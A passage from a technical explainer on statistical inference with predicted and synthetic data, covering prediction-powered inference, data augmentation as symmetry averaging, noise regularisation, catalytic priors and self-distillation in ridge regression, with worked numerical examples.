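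PPI is also closely related to doubly robust estimation for missing data, if we treat the unlabelled cases as having missing outcomes. The analyst predicts every outcome, averages the predictions, and adds the errors on the labelled cases, each divided by that case's probability of having a label. Either the predictions or the probabilities have to be right, but not both, as with the doubly robust estimate of a treatment's effect. Under PPI the researcher chooses the labelled cases at random and so knows the probabilities exactly, which means the predictions can be arbitrarily bad. With equal probabilities, the doubly robust estimator is PPI++ with λ = 1/(1 + n/N), or 0.99 in the example.

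Those probabilities matter when labelling isn't random. Suppose half the requests come from Wikipedia, where the model overstates politeness by 20 points, and half from Stack Exchange, where it makes no error on average. The overall error is 10 points. If 80 of the 100 labels come from Wikipedia, PPI will measure an error of about 16 points and put the estimate 6 points too low. Dividing each labelled request's error by its probability of being labelled brings the measured error back to 10 points.

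Abdel-Azim and colleagues recommend another method, SynSurr, for linear regressions in which only some people's outcomes are known. The analyst predicts everyone's outcome, regresses the predictions on the explanatory variables of interest, and adds the residuals as an extra variable in the regression on the labelled cases. The residuals are uncorrelated with the explanatory variables of interest, so in large samples adding them leaves those variables' coefficients unchanged, but they explain some of the noise. According to Abdel-Azim and colleagues, SynSurr remains valid when labelling depends on observed characteristics, whereas ordinary PPI requires labels to be missing completely at random.

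### The cost of estimating the weight

Angelopoulos and colleagues write that PPI++ intervals always improve on those from labels alone. This is a large-sample result. The analyst has to estimate λ from the same scarce labels, and Mani and colleagues calculated what that costs. For normally distributed data and unlimited predictions, the variance of PPI++ is

(Var(Y)/n) × [n/(n − 1) − ρ² × (n − 2)/(n − 1)],

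where ρ is the correlation between predictions and outcomes. This is lower than the variance from labels alone only if ρ is above 1/√(n − 2) in absolute value. The threshold is 0.24 with 20 labels and 0.10 with 100.

With useless predictions and 100 labels, tuning the weight raises the variance by 1%. The increase is larger when the predictions are good. At a correlation of 0.9, the formula gives a variance of 0.0021, compared with 0.0019 if the right weight were known in advance. With 20 labels the increase is about 50%, but the variance is still far lower than with the labels alone.

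The reported intervals are a bigger problem in small samples. The usual formula for the PPI++ variance starts with the variance for labels alone and subtracts a term that is never negative, so its intervals are narrower even when the estimate is worse. Mani and colleagues tested this on the AlphaFold data, where predictions and labels have a correlation of 0.81. With 20 labels, the PPI++ intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time, less often than intervals from labels alone.

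Cross-fitting fixes the coverage here too. The analyst estimates λ on one half of the labels, applies it to the other half, then swaps the halves and averages the results. This raises the threshold to 0.35 with 20 labels and 0.14 with 100. On the AlphaFold data, the cross-fitted version began to beat the labels alone at about 20 labels, and the ordinary version did so at about 10.

### Generated records and simulated survey answers

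So far the inputs have been real and only the labels have come from a model. Byun, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Inference with Imperfect Synthetic Data*, extend the correction to records that are generated entirely. They start with a small set of texts labelled by people and a much larger set of unlabelled texts, and use GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, as the generator:

1. GPT-4o labels every real text.
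2. For each real text, GPT-4o writes a new text based on it, and labels that as well.
3. The analyst runs the regression of interest on the human labels. The analyst also runs it on GPT-4o's labels and on the generated texts, once for the cases that people labelled and once for all cases.
4. If the generated texts give a different answer for the human-labelled cases than for all cases, those cases are probably unusual, and the estimator adjusts the human-label result. It chooses the size of the adjustment from how closely the errors in the different regressions move together.

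Step 2 makes this possible. If GPT-4o had written its texts without basing them on particular real ones, they would give no information about whether the human-labelled sample was unusual, and the correct weight on them would be zero.

Byun and colleagues tested the method on four questions, such as whether hedging affects how polite a request seems and how a legislator's ideology relates to the subject of their bills. They ran linear and logistic regressions for each, with 200 trials per setting. Their method had the lowest mean squared error in all eight cases, and with few labels it cut the error by more than half. Its confidence intervals maintained their coverage, whereas estimates from GPT-4o's labels or texts alone were badly biased. Adding the generated texts always gave better results than using only GPT-4o's labels of real texts. With an adapted version of PPI++, the generated texts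 didn't help in five of the eight cases.

The gain from generated texts is limited. Under Byun and colleagues' theory, they would add nothing if GPT-4o's labels already captured everything the real text reveals about the human label. The correction could also be biased by the way the texts are generated. When GPT-4o writes a new text, it is given the human-coded features of a labelled text but only its own guesses at those features for an unlabelled one. The correction assumes that the same process produces both sets of generated texts, so systematic errors in the guesses could bias the correction.

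Simulated survey answers were part of the motivation for this work, though the experiments used only existing texts. To apply the same logic to a poll, a pollster would need the model to answer as each real respondent, based on their age, education and so on, and also as a large random sample of people from the population. Comparing the first set of answers with the respondents' real ones measures the model's error. If simulated and real answers had a correlation of 0.3, 100 respondents and 10,000 simulated people would give the precision of about 110 respondents. At 0.5 it would be about 133. A model that can't predict which respondents will say yes is no help, even if it reproduces the national average perfectly.

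The correction is also useful in clinical trials. Poulet and colleagues (2025) used PPI with predicted outcomes for trial patients, which improved statistical power and kept the estimated treatment effect valid. Kulynych and colleagues, who object to adding artificial patients to trials, point to this work.

Sometimes the analyst has no real records because an agency has released only artificial ones. *GLM Inference with AI-Generated Synthetic Data Using Misspecified Linear Regression* proposes that the agency also publish a table of sums of products between the real variables, which is enough to compute an ordinary linear regression on the real data exactly. On the real data, the fitted values from this regression and from a logistic regression have the same sums of products with the predictors. The analyst therefore looks for the logistic coefficients that make this true on the artificial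 records. This calculation doesn't use the artificial outcomes, which are the hardest part to generate well. Under the paper's assumptions, errors shrink at the usual rate of 1/√n, which estimates from neural generators often fail to reach.

### Training on a corrected loss

The correction can also be applied to the loss, the measure of error that a learner minimises in training:

corrected loss = loss on the real labels + λ × (loss on predictions for unlabelled cases − loss on predictions for labelled cases).

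For any fixed learner, this corrected loss has the same expected value as the loss on unlimited real labels. With λ = 1/(1 + n/N), it is the loss used in doubly robust self-training. Ordinary self-training pools real and predicted labels. Suppose the learner is estimating a single average, and the predictions from the earlier example are all too high by 0.1. Using 100 real labels alone gives a mean squared error of 0.0100. Pooling them with 10,000 predictions gives 0.0099, almost all of it from bias, while the corrected loss gives 0.0020.

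This works less well for flexible learners. Suppose a labelled case has a real label of 1 and a predicted label of 0. If the learner outputs h, the case contributes (1 − h)² − λh² to the corrected loss under squared error. With 100 labels and 10,000 predictions, λ is about 0.99 and the contribution is smallest at h = 101. A neural network that could change its output for this case alone would minimize the loss by outputting 101, even though the real label is 1. The loss is unbiased for a learner chosen in advance, but training searches for the learner with the lowest loss.

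A linear or logistic regression is much less free to change its output for one case alone, because doing so changes its output for many others. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the corrected loss for these models is convex when λ is between 0 and 1, so standard methods can find its minimum. A neural network needs some other restraint, such as a smaller λ or stopping training early.

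## When do altered copies of real examples help?

Altered copies help when the alteration leaves the label unchanged and the learner does not already account for this. For example, a photograph of a cat still shows a cat when flipped left to right. Training on both versions teaches the learner that flipping doesn't change the label, which it would otherwise need many more photographs to learn. Copies can also act as a regulariser, which can help even when they are unrealistic and their labels slightly wrong.

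A developer knows that a rotated cat is still a cat. A statistician with a simple model could write that knowledge into the likelihood, but it is hard to write it into the equations of a neural network. Dale and colleagues point out that developers who judge a model only by its results on held-out data may have no way to express such knowledge other than training on altered copies.

Statisticians also use "data augmentation" to mean a method of computing posterior distributions, which Martin Tanner and Wing Hung Wong named in 1987. The method alternates between drawing missing values given the parameters and drawing parameters given the completed data. Chen, Dobriban and Lee (2019) call the shared name unfortunate in *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation*.

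### Averaging over a symmetry

Suppose an analyst has 100 readings from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and wants to estimate the share of the population above 1. The true share is 15.87%. The analyst knows that the distribution is symmetric about zero, but not that it is normal.

Without using the symmetry, the analyst counts the readings above 1. Each reading contributes 1 or 0 to the count, with a variance of 0.1335. The analyst then adds a sign-flipped copy of every reading, so that 1.3 gains a partner at −1.3, and counts again. Each pair averages one half if the real reading is above 1 or below −1, and zero otherwise. The expected share above 1 is still 15.87%, but the variance per real reading falls to 0.0542. The 100 readings with their copies therefore estimate the share as precisely as about 246 readings without copies.

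The law of total variance explains the reduction. An orbit is a set of values that the alterations can turn into one another, which here is a pair such as {1.3, −1.3}. Let f(X) be the quantity that the analyst averages, and let f̄(X) be its average over the orbit of X.

1. If the symmetry is exact, both members of an orbit are equally likely. So f̄(X) is the expected value of f(X) for someone who knows the orbit but not the sign.
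2. Averaging f̄(X) over all orbits therefore gives the same mean as f(X).
3. The variance splits into two parts: Var f(X) = Var f̄(X) + the average variance of f within an orbit.
4. The last term cannot be negative, so Var f̄(X) ≤ Var f(X).

In the example, f varies within an orbit only if the reading is more than 1 away from zero, which happens 31.7% of the time. In those orbits, f is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its variance is 0.25. The within-orbit term is therefore 0.317 × 0.25 = 0.0793. Averaging over the orbit removes this term, which is noise from the sign of the reading given the symmetry, and reduces the variance from 0.1335 to 0.0542.

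Chen and colleagues prove that averaging an estimator over a group of alterations keeps its bias the same and cannot raise its variance, provided the data have exactly the same distribution after each alteration. A group is a set in which every alteration can be undone and any two can be combined into another in the set. They note that the variance result also holds for alterations that cannot be undone, such as cropping, as long as the distribution stays the same. *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks* (2020) describes the averaging as a form of Rao–Blackwellization, a classical method of improving an estimator by averaging out irrelevant details of the data.

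### How much a symmetry is worth

The gain from altered copies depends on how much altering the data changes the estimate. Chen and colleagues simulated vectors of 100 normally distributed readings whose means were the same in reverse order, a simple model of the left-right symmetry of a face. Averaging each vector with its reversal halved the mean squared error, because it estimated each mean from two independent readings instead of one.

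Larger groups of transformations can reduce error much more. Suppose an outcome depends on 100 inputs, and shuffling the inputs never changes it. A linear regression should then have 100 equal coefficients. If the inputs are uncorrelated and suitably scaled, estimating the coefficients separately gives a total squared error of 100 times the noise variance. Averaging the estimates over all shuffles reduces this error to the noise variance.

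Altered copies don't improve the estimate if the quantity of interest already respects the symmetry. Suppose the analyst with 100 readings wants to estimate the share that are more than 1 away from zero. Flipping a reading's sign doesn't change whether it counts, so adding the copies leaves the estimate unchanged. But an analyst who treats the 200 values as independent will report half the true variance, and the 95% interval will contain the true share only 83% of the time. The analyst can get a valid error bar by scoring each value 1 if it counts and 0 if it doesn't, averaging the scores of each real reading and its copy, and measuring the spread of those 100 averages.

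Adding copies also doesn't always make full use of a symmetry. An analyst who knew that the distribution was normal as well as symmetric about zero could estimate its variance and use that to calculate the share above 1. The resulting estimate of the share has a variance of about 0.0293 per reading, roughly half that of the estimate with copies. Chen and colleagues call this approach constrained estimation. It is often impractical for neural networks, because nobody has a convenient description of all the weights for which a network gives the same output when a picture is rotated, shifted or rescaled.

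Developers usually apply a new random alteration each time an example comes up in training. On average, this is the same as minimising the loss averaged over all the alterations. If the developer instead makes a fixed number of copies, some of the noise remains. In the sign-flipping example, making five copies of each reading, each with a one-half chance of having its sign flipped, gives a variance of 0.0700 instead of 0.0542.

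### Symmetries that are only roughly true

Now suppose the distribution is normal with variance 1 but its mean is 0.2, so the symmetry is false. The share above 1 is 21.2% and the share below −1 is 11.5%. With copies, the analyst estimates the average of the two, 16.3%, which is a bias of −0.048. The copies still reduce the variance per reading, from 0.167 to 0.055. These are the mean squared errors:

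| Readings | Without copies | With copies |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0167 | 0.0078 |
| 25 | 0.0067 | 0.0045 |
| 48 | 0.0035 | 0.0035 |
| 100 | 0.0017 | 0.0029 |
| 1,000 | 0.0002 | 0.0024 |

The copies help with fewer than about 48 readings and hurt with more, because additional readings reduce the variance but not the bias. The copies may begin to hurt before the asymmetry is detected, since a standard test of whether the mean is zero would detect it only about 28% of the time with 48 readings.

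The analyst could also give the copies less weight. With 100 readings, giving the flipped values 15% of the total weight instead of half reduces the error to 0.0014, which is lower than with no copies. But the best weight depends on how far the data are from symmetric, and with 1,000 readings it is only about 2%.

Chen and colleagues prove that this kind of bias can never exceed the average Wasserstein distance between the estimator's values on altered data and on real data. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance one would have to move one set of values to turn it into the other. In the example, the two shares differ by 0.097 and half of the values are flipped, so the limit is 0.048, which equals the actual bias.

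For images, the symmetry can depend on the label. A cat is still a cat upside down, but a handwritten 6 becomes a 9.

Even correct labels don't guarantee a benefit, because the theorem also requires altered examples to be as common as the originals. Suppose the true relationship is y = x², and all real inputs lie evenly between 0 and 1. Changing the sign of x doesn't change the label, since (−x)² = x². A learner that can only fit straight lines does well on the real inputs, with a mean squared error of 0.0056 when there is no noise. Adding the sign-flipped copies makes the best line flat and raises the error on real inputs 16-fold, to 0.0889. A learner that could fit a parabola would not have this problem. Similarly, adding upside-down photographs may make a small classifier less accurate on upright ones, because it must also fit orientations that rarely occur.

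### Noise as a penalty

Many developers add random noise to inputs and keep the labels unchanged. This makes the labels slightly wrong, because the true average outcome usually changes a little when the input does. *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (Bishop, 1995) explains why adding noise can still help.

Take one input x, a label y and a learner with output f(x). Add noise e with mean zero and a small variance s².

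1. For small noise, f(x + e) ≈ f(x) + e f′(x) + ½e² f″(x), where f′ is the slope of the output and f″ is its curvature.
2. Averaged over the noise, the squared error is approximately (f(x) − y)² + s² f′(x)² + s² (f(x) − y) f″(x).
3. A flexible learner with plenty of data ends up with f(x) close to the average label at x. The last term therefore averages out to almost nothing.
4. What remains is the ordinary squared error plus s² f′(x)², a penalty on steep slopes.

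For a linear model the curvature is zero, so the result is exact for noise of any size. The slopes are the coefficients, so the penalty is s² times the sum of their squares, which is the penalty used in ridge regression.

Suppose the squares of 100 inputs add up to 100, and the developer adds noise with variance 0.25 to an unlimited number of copies. Over the whole dataset, the noise adds a penalty of 100 × 0.25 = 25 times the squared slope, which multiplies the fitted slope by 100/(100 + 25) = 0.8. If the outcomes have a noise variance of 1, the unpenalised slope has a standard error of 0.1 and a mean squared error of 0.0100. The noisy copies reduce the mean squared error to 0.0068 if the true slope is 0.1, but raise it to 0.0464 if the true slope is 1. They help if the true slope is less than three standard errors from zero.

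A single invented data point with input 5 and outcome 0 adds the same penalty, (0 − 5w)² = 25w², to the squared error for a slope w. With p coefficients, ridge regression with a penalty of λ is the same as ordinary least squares with p extra points. Each extra point has √λ for one input and zero for the other inputs and the outcome, and it need not be a point that could occur in real data.

Symmetry and noise are closer than they look. For squared error, the loss averaged over copies with the same label always equals

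(label − average output over the copies)² + variance of the output across the copies.

The second term penalises a learner whose output changes from copy to copy. If the alteration leaves the correct label unchanged, the true relationship gives every copy the same output and is not penalised. Adding noise to the inputs penalises even the true relationship, unless that relationship is flat, and so causes bias. Self-distillation can also shrink a fit, but it uses the learner's own predictions instead of altered inputs.

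### Blended examples

Ordinary training minimises the error on the observed examples alone. Vicinal risk minimisation, which Olivier Chapelle and colleagues proposed in 2000, spreads each example over a small neighbourhood and minimises the average error there. Adding Gaussian noise to the inputs is one way to do this.

Mixup, which Hongyi Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2017, blends two examples in random proportions and blends their labels in the same proportions. A picture that is 70% cat and 30% dog gets the label "70% cat, 30% dog".

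A blended label is right on average if the true relationship is a straight line, and biased otherwise. If y = x², blending the examples (0, 0) and (2, 4) equally gives (1, 2), but the correct outcome at 1 is 1. Mixup therefore pulls the learner towards straight lines between the training examples. Chen and colleagues group mixup with noise and random masking as smoothing methods that do not rely on an exact symmetry. They report that experiments with such methods have found lower test error and more robust models.

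### Invented data as a prior

Bayesian statisticians have long treated priors as imaginary data. If a treatment cures all four patients who try it, the raw estimate of the cure rate is 100%. Adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure lowers the estimate to 5/6, or 83%, which is also the posterior mean under a uniform prior.

Catalytic priors, described earlier, apply the idea to models with many parameters, using data simulated from a simpler model. Dongming Huang, Nathan Stein, Donald Rubin and Samuel Kou introduced them in 2020. Huang, Wang and colleagues recommend simulating at least 400 points, or four times the number of parameters if that is larger. Each of the M simulated points gets a weight of τ/M, so together they count as τ observations however many there are. A simple choice for τ is the number of parameters.

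For linear regression with known noise variance, the posterior mean is

(X′X + (τ/M) X\*′X\*)⁻¹ (X′Y + (τ/M) X\*′Y\*),

where X and Y are the real inputs and outcomes, X\* and Y\* are the simulated ones, and the prime means transpose. If the simulated outcomes are all zero and the simulated inputs are uncorrelated with an average square of 1, this is ridge regression with a penalty of τ.

Huang, Wang and colleagues tried the method on a randomised job-search programme in San Diego in the 1980s. They modelled employment with 12 coefficients for participants and 12 for the control group, and simulated 400 people with a total weight of 24. Each simulated person's outcome was the group's employment rate, so the prior pulled the predictions towards the same chance of employment for everyone in the group. The simulated people also had outcomes both with and without the programme, which is impossible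 for real people. They found that the programme raised the probability of employment, in line with earlier work. *Bayesian inference on Cox regression models using catalytic prior distributions* (2023) extends the approach to Cox regression, a standard model of how long people survive or wait for an event.

If the simple model is badly wrong, the low weight limits the damage, since 24 simulated observations matter little beside several thousand real ones.

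### When copies increase the variance

The guarantee of lower variance applies to averaging an estimator over the alterations. Developers usually pool all the copies and fit once, which can behave differently. Huang, Orbanz and Austern (2022) worked out the effect for several estimators in *Data Augmentation in the Underparameterized and Overparameterized Regimes*.

For simple averages, altered copies cannot raise the variance if the altered data are no more variable than the originals. An exact symmetry ensures this but isn't necessary, though without one the copies may add bias. If the symmetry is exact, copies also cannot raise the large-sample variance of estimators that behave approximately like averages.

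Copies can also increase the variance of a strongly curved estimator. One of their examples has the form exp(−z²), where z is a rescaled average. Suppose z has mean zero and a standard deviation of 4, and copies halve that to 2. The variance of exp(−z²) then rises from 0.094 to 0.131. With the wider spread, z is usually so far from zero that exp(−z²) is close to 0 and hardly varies. With the narrower spread, z is more often in the range where the function changes quickly.

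Ridge regression is a more practical case. In simulations by Huang, Orbanz and Austern, altered copies made a fitted coefficient vary less from dataset to dataset but made the test error vary more. They show that the test error can become more variable even when the symmetry is exact. That makes a model's performance harder to predict, but not necessarily worse on average.

They also found that noisy copies can fail as a regulariser if there are too few of them. Without copies or a penalty, the error of a linear regression rises sharply when the number of coefficients is close to the number of examples. The model then has just enough coefficients to fit every noisy point exactly, which often requires huge values. With 200 examples and five noisy copies of each, the spike near 200 coefficients almost disappeared, but a new one appeared near 1,000, the total number of copies. Adding fresh noise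 at every training step avoids the second spike, because the number of copies is effectively unlimited. The difference matters most for text, where good alterations take a lot of work to produce and developers often make a fixed set in advance.

The effect of random masking, which blanks out some of the inputs, also depends on the size of the model. According to *The good, the bad and the ugly sides of data augmentation* (2022), the variance in linear regression becomes small when examples far outnumber inputs, and the developer can keep the bias small too by masking less. The variance also becomes small when inputs far outnumber examples, but the bias can then remain large however much the developer masks.

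More recent theory does not assume symmetry. *Characterizing the Generalization Error of Random Feature Regression with Arbitrary Data-Augmentation* (Morisset, Durmus and Hardy, 2026) studies networks in which only the last layer is trained. It gives a formula that closely matches the test error in large problems, even if the alterations change the labels or distort the inputs. The formula depends only on the real data, the averages of the altered copies, and how the copies vary around those averages. As in the decomposition above, this variation acts as a penalty, which is strongest for the features that the alterations change most.

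In experiments on simulated normal data, altered copies greatly reduced the variance over a wide range of ridge penalties. When the fixed layers could not represent the true relationship exactly, the bias did not always rise as the variance fell. Reducing variance usually increases bias in a correctly specified model, but a misspecified model is already biased, and a penalty can happen to move it closer to the true relationship.

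## Why can a model improve by learning from its own predictions?

A model can improve by learning from its own predictions because retraining changes how strongly it is regularised. Self-distillation on the original inputs uses no new data, so it adds no information about the world. It shrinks the fit, which reduces the error if the model had fitted too much noise and raises it otherwise. Predictions on new inputs can help more, because those inputs are real data and may help locate the boundary between classes.

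In this field, researchers call the generator the teacher and the learner the student. The student trains on

target = (1 − ξ) × real label + ξ × teacher's prediction,

where ξ is the mixing weight. With ξ = 1, called pure distillation, the student ignores the real labels. With ξ = −1, the method is twicing.

### Shrinking twice

We can calculate the effect exactly for ridge regression. If we rotate the inputs so that they are uncorrelated in the training data, we can treat each direction separately. The eigenvalue d of a direction is the sum of the squared inputs along it. With a penalty λ, ridge regression multiplies the ordinary least-squares coefficient by s = d/(d + λ). A student fitted to these predictions with the same penalty multiplies the coefficient by s again, as when a smoother is refitted to its own output, so the total factor is s².

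Suppose two directions have eigenvalues 9 and 1, and the penalty and noise variance are both 1. The teacher's factors are 0.9 and 0.5, and the student's are 0.81 and 0.25. The squared error in each direction is (1 − factor)² × (true coefficient)² + factor²/d, where d is the direction's eigenvalue.

If the true coefficients are (1, 0), the teacher's error is 0.01 + 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.35, and the student's is 0.036 + 0.073 + 0.063 = 0.17. Most of the gain comes from the second direction, where the teacher fitted only noise. Raising the teacher's penalty instead would lower the error to 0.185 at best. The student does better because squaring the factors shrinks the weak direction much more than the strong one.

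If the true coefficients are (1, 1), the teacher's error is 0.60 and the student's is 0.73. The best penalty for a direction is the noise variance divided by the squared coefficient, which is 1 in both directions, so the teacher already shrinks both coefficients by the right amount.

Further rounds of pure distillation keep shrinking the fitted coefficients. With true coefficients (1, 0), the error falls from 0.35 on the first fit to 0.17 on the second and 0.15 on the third, then rises to 0.17 on the fourth, 0.21 on the fifth and 0.44 on the tenth. It approaches 1 as both coefficients shrink to zero.

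*Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space* (Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett, 2020) proves a similar result for flexible curves. The method finds the smoothest curve whose average squared distance from the targets is within a set tolerance. Each round shrinks the targets for the next, until a flat line at zero is within the tolerance and the fit collapses. In an example with 11 noisy points from a sine wave, the first rounds improved the curve, later ones flattened it too much, and it collapsed after four fits. Each round used average predictions, which have no sampling noise, so shrinkage alone caused the collapse.

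Accepting a larger training error also regularises a model, but not in the same way as retraining it on its own predictions. With eigenvalues of 9 and 1, a single ridge fit multiplies the strong direction by at most nine times the factor it applies to the weak one, however large the penalty. Four successive fits with a penalty of 1, each trained on the previous fit's predictions, give a ratio of 10.5, and the ratio keeps growing with more rounds.

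### The best mixing weight

*Optimal Unconstrained Self-Distillation in Ridge Regression* (Dang, Patil and Rinaldo, 2026) allows ξ, the weight on the teacher's predictions in the student's training targets, to be any real number and derives its best value. Ridge predictions are linear in the labels, so the student's predictions mix, with the same weights, the teacher's predictions and those of a student trained only on the teacher's output. If the teacher's shrinkage factor in a direction is s, the student's is (1 − ξ)s + ξs², or s − ξs(1 − s).

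1. The derivative of s = d/(d + λ) with respect to λ is −d/(d + λ)². So s(1 − s) = −λ × ds/dλ.
2. The student's factor is therefore s + ξλ × ds/dλ. A positive ξ moves the fit in the direction that a higher penalty would, and a negative ξ moves it in the direction of a lower one.
3. Let R(λ) be the teacher's squared prediction error, R′ its derivative, and D the average squared difference between the predictions of the teacher and the purely distilled student. The student's error is R + ξλR′ + ξ²D.
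4. This is lowest at ξ\* = −λR′/(2D), where it equals R − λ²R′²/(4D).

The best student is therefore strictly better than the teacher whenever R′ is not zero, that is, whenever a small change in the penalty would change the teacher's error. The sign of ξ\* is opposite to the sign of R′. An under-regularised teacher needs a positive ξ and an over-regularised one needs a negative ξ. Dang and colleagues prove this without assumptions about how the data arose, and it also holds for test data from a different distribution. In the example with eigenvalues 9 and 1, the formulas give:

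| True coefficients | Penalty | Teacher's error | Error with ξ = 1 | Best ξ | Error with best ξ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.35 | 0.17 | 1.75 | 0.13 |
| (1, 1) | 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 4.98 | 0.60 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0 | 0.60 |
| (1, 1) | 9 | 1.10 | 1.55 | −2.14 | 0.71 |

In the last row, where the teacher is over-regularised, pure distillation makes the fit much worse, while a negative ξ removes most of the excess error. In the second row, where the teacher's penalty is far too small, self-distillation produces a student almost as good as the best ridge fit. Dang and colleagues find the same improvement for under-penalised teachers in large problems with equally informative inputs. With one input for every five examples and a signal twice as strong as the noise, the best student of an almost unpenalised teacher comes within 0.01% of the lowest possible error.

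At the best ridge penalty, R′ and ξ\* are both zero. A student with a different penalty may still do better than any ridge fit, as in the first row, where it reaches 0.13 compared with 0.185 for the best ridge fit. Dang and colleagues give a test based on R″, the curvature of R. Self-distillation can beat the best ridge fit when D is less than λ²R″/2 at the best penalty. Two of their four real datasets passed this test, and self-distillation beat the best ridge fit on those two only.

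The experiments covered blog comments, crime rates, air quality and image features from a trained network. Developers usually search only for values of ξ between 0 and 1, but in the three cases where the best ξ was plotted, it fell in that interval only for a narrow range of penalties.

### Real labels are needed to choose ξ

At a penalty of 1, the best ξ was 1.75 for one set of true coefficients and 0 for the other. You can't tell such cases apart from the teacher's predictions alone; doing so requires comparing predictions with real labels.

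*Understanding the Gains from Repeated Self-Distillation* (Pareek, Du and Oh, 2024) uses held-out labels to choose ξ. Since the error is a quadratic function of ξ, measuring it at three values of ξ is enough to find the minimum. In the first row of the table, the errors at ξ = −1, 0 and 1 are 0.67, 0.35 and 0.17, so the minimum is at ξ = 1.75.

Dang and colleagues reuse the training labels to estimate ξ\* from one teacher and one purely distilled student, without a search. They use generalised cross-validation, which here divides each training error by 1 − (sum of the factors)/n. The estimated errors closely followed the test errors, particularly on image features. The pipeline stays closed because it uses only the original labels. But improvement is guaranteed only for the true ξ\*, and a poor estimate from a few noisy labels can leave the student worse than the teacher.

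### Noisy labels

*Understanding Self-Distillation in the Presence of Label Noise* (Das and Sanghavi, 2023) shows that in linear regression, the best weight ξ on the teacher's prediction rises with label noise and can exceed 1. When ξ is above 1, the real label gets a negative weight, 1 − ξ. For example, if the teacher predicts 0.6, the label is 1 and ξ is 1.5, the student's target is 1.5 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.4.

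The teacher's prediction still contains part of the noise in the labels. In a direction where s = 0.5, the teacher keeps half of the noise, a student with ξ = 1 keeps a quarter, and a student with ξ = 2 keeps none. The student loses the same share of the signal, so a large ξ helps only in directions that are mostly noise.

Das and Sanghavi also trained image classifiers on features from a frozen network, after replacing some of the labels with random wrong ones. These are the changes in test accuracy from pure distillation, in percentage points:

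| Labels corrupted | Caltech-256 | CIFAR-100 | Food-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.04 | −0.23 | −0.37 |
| 10% | +2.51 | +0.63 | +0.10 |
| 30% | +6.14 | +1.34 | +0.47 |
| 50% | +8.54 | +2.11 | +1.12 |

With clean labels, pure distillation did nothing or slightly hurt. With half the labels wrong on Caltech-256, raising ξ from 1 to 1.5 increased the gain to 10.0 points. On features from a different network, the best ξ tested was 3.5, which gave a gain of 5.9 points, compared with 2.0 at ξ = 1. Every teacher used the same default penalty, so some of the gain may come from that penalty being too weak for such noisy labels.

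A formula in *Rethinking Self-Distillation* (2024) shows how a student can correct labels that its teacher got wrong. After t fits, the prediction for a training example is a weighted average of three things:

- the example's own label, with weight pᵗ
- the average label of all examples in its true class, with weight qᵗ − pᵗ
- equal probabilities for every class, with weight 1 − qᵗ

Here p is smaller than q, so the example's own label loses influence faster than the class average does.

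Suppose 60% of cat photographs are labelled "cat" and 40% are labelled "dog". For a cat mislabelled "dog", with p = 0.3 and q = 0.9, the teacher gives a weight of 0.3 to the photograph's own label, 0.6 to the labels of similar photographs and 0.1 to an even split between "cat" and "dog". Its probability for "cat" is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.1/2 = 0.41, so it repeats the mistake. After the second fit, the weights are 0.09, 0.72 and 0.19, and the probability of "cat" rises to 0.72 × 0.6 + 0.19/2 = 0.53. The student gets the cat right without any new labels because it relies more on similar photographs.

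Das and Sanghavi prove a similar result for logistic regression with two classes. When few labels are wrong, the teacher classifies every example correctly. When nearly half are wrong, neither model recovers the correct labels. In between, the teacher repeats every wrong label, but the student classifies every example correctly. At one setting of the penalty, the theorem covers error rates from 37.5% to 46.1%, so with 40% of labels flipped, the teacher classifies 60% of the examples correctly and the student 100%. The proof makes strong assumptions, including that all pairs of examples in the same class are equally similar and that examples in different classes have zero similarity.

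### Several rounds with tuned weights

Repeated pure distillation eventually ruins the fit, but choosing ξ well in each round prevents this. Each round adds a free parameter, which gives more control over the factor in each direction.

With true coefficients (1, 0), the ideal factors are 0.9 and 0. Suppose the penalty is 1 and each student trains on a mixture of the real labels and the previous model's predictions. A first round with ξ = −1.11 gives factors of 1.00 and 0.78, and a second round with ξ = 4.5 gives 0.90 and 0. The error falls to 0.10, the lowest that any pair of factors can achieve. The first student has an error of 0.72, which is worse than its teacher's, so a developer who picked the best ξ one round at a time would miss this pair of values.

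Pareek and colleagues prove that, with r directions, r rounds are enough to reach the ideal factors if no two directions have the same eigenvalue. If the signal lies in only one direction, the error can be lower than that of the best ridge fit or the best single round by a factor proportional to r. There is no gain over ridge regression if all the eigenvalues are equal or if the true coefficients are the same size in every direction.

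They tried two rounds on real data, choosing the weights with validation labels. On an air-quality dataset, the test error was 2.01 for ridge regression, 1.99 after one round and 1.06 after two. The chosen weights were −0.9 and −16.2, and such extreme values are common when eigenvalues are close together. The error did not improve on a dataset of household energy use. An analyst who knew the ideal factors could apply them directly without retraining, but they are hard to estimate from the labels.

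### Without the training data

Sometimes a developer can query a model but no longer has its training data, perhaps for privacy reasons. In their paper on prediction-only distillation, Dang and colleagues train a student on the teacher's predictions for new, unlabelled inputs, then mix the two models' predictions. For ridge regression in large problems, they prove that the best mixture is strictly better than the teacher for almost every pair of penalties. This holds even if the new inputs are random noise, because they only shrink the teacher's coefficients.

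Unlabelled inputs are not enough to find the right mixture. A teacher that predicts 2x gives the same outputs whether the true relationship is 1.5x or 3x, although one calls for shrinking the predictions and the other for stretching them. Dang and colleagues therefore use a small set of labelled examples that neither model trained on. The estimate of ξ is

average of (label − teacher) × (student − teacher) ÷ average of (student − teacher)²,

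which requires no further training. These labels are an external signal, much like the few real labels that correct an estimate in prediction-powered inference.

Adding unlabelled inputs can increase the error of the best mixture when the penalties are held fixed. In the ridge paper, Dang and colleagues also found that retraining on the original inputs was at least as good as retraining on new ones when there were equally many of each and all directions were equally informative.

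### When new inputs carry information

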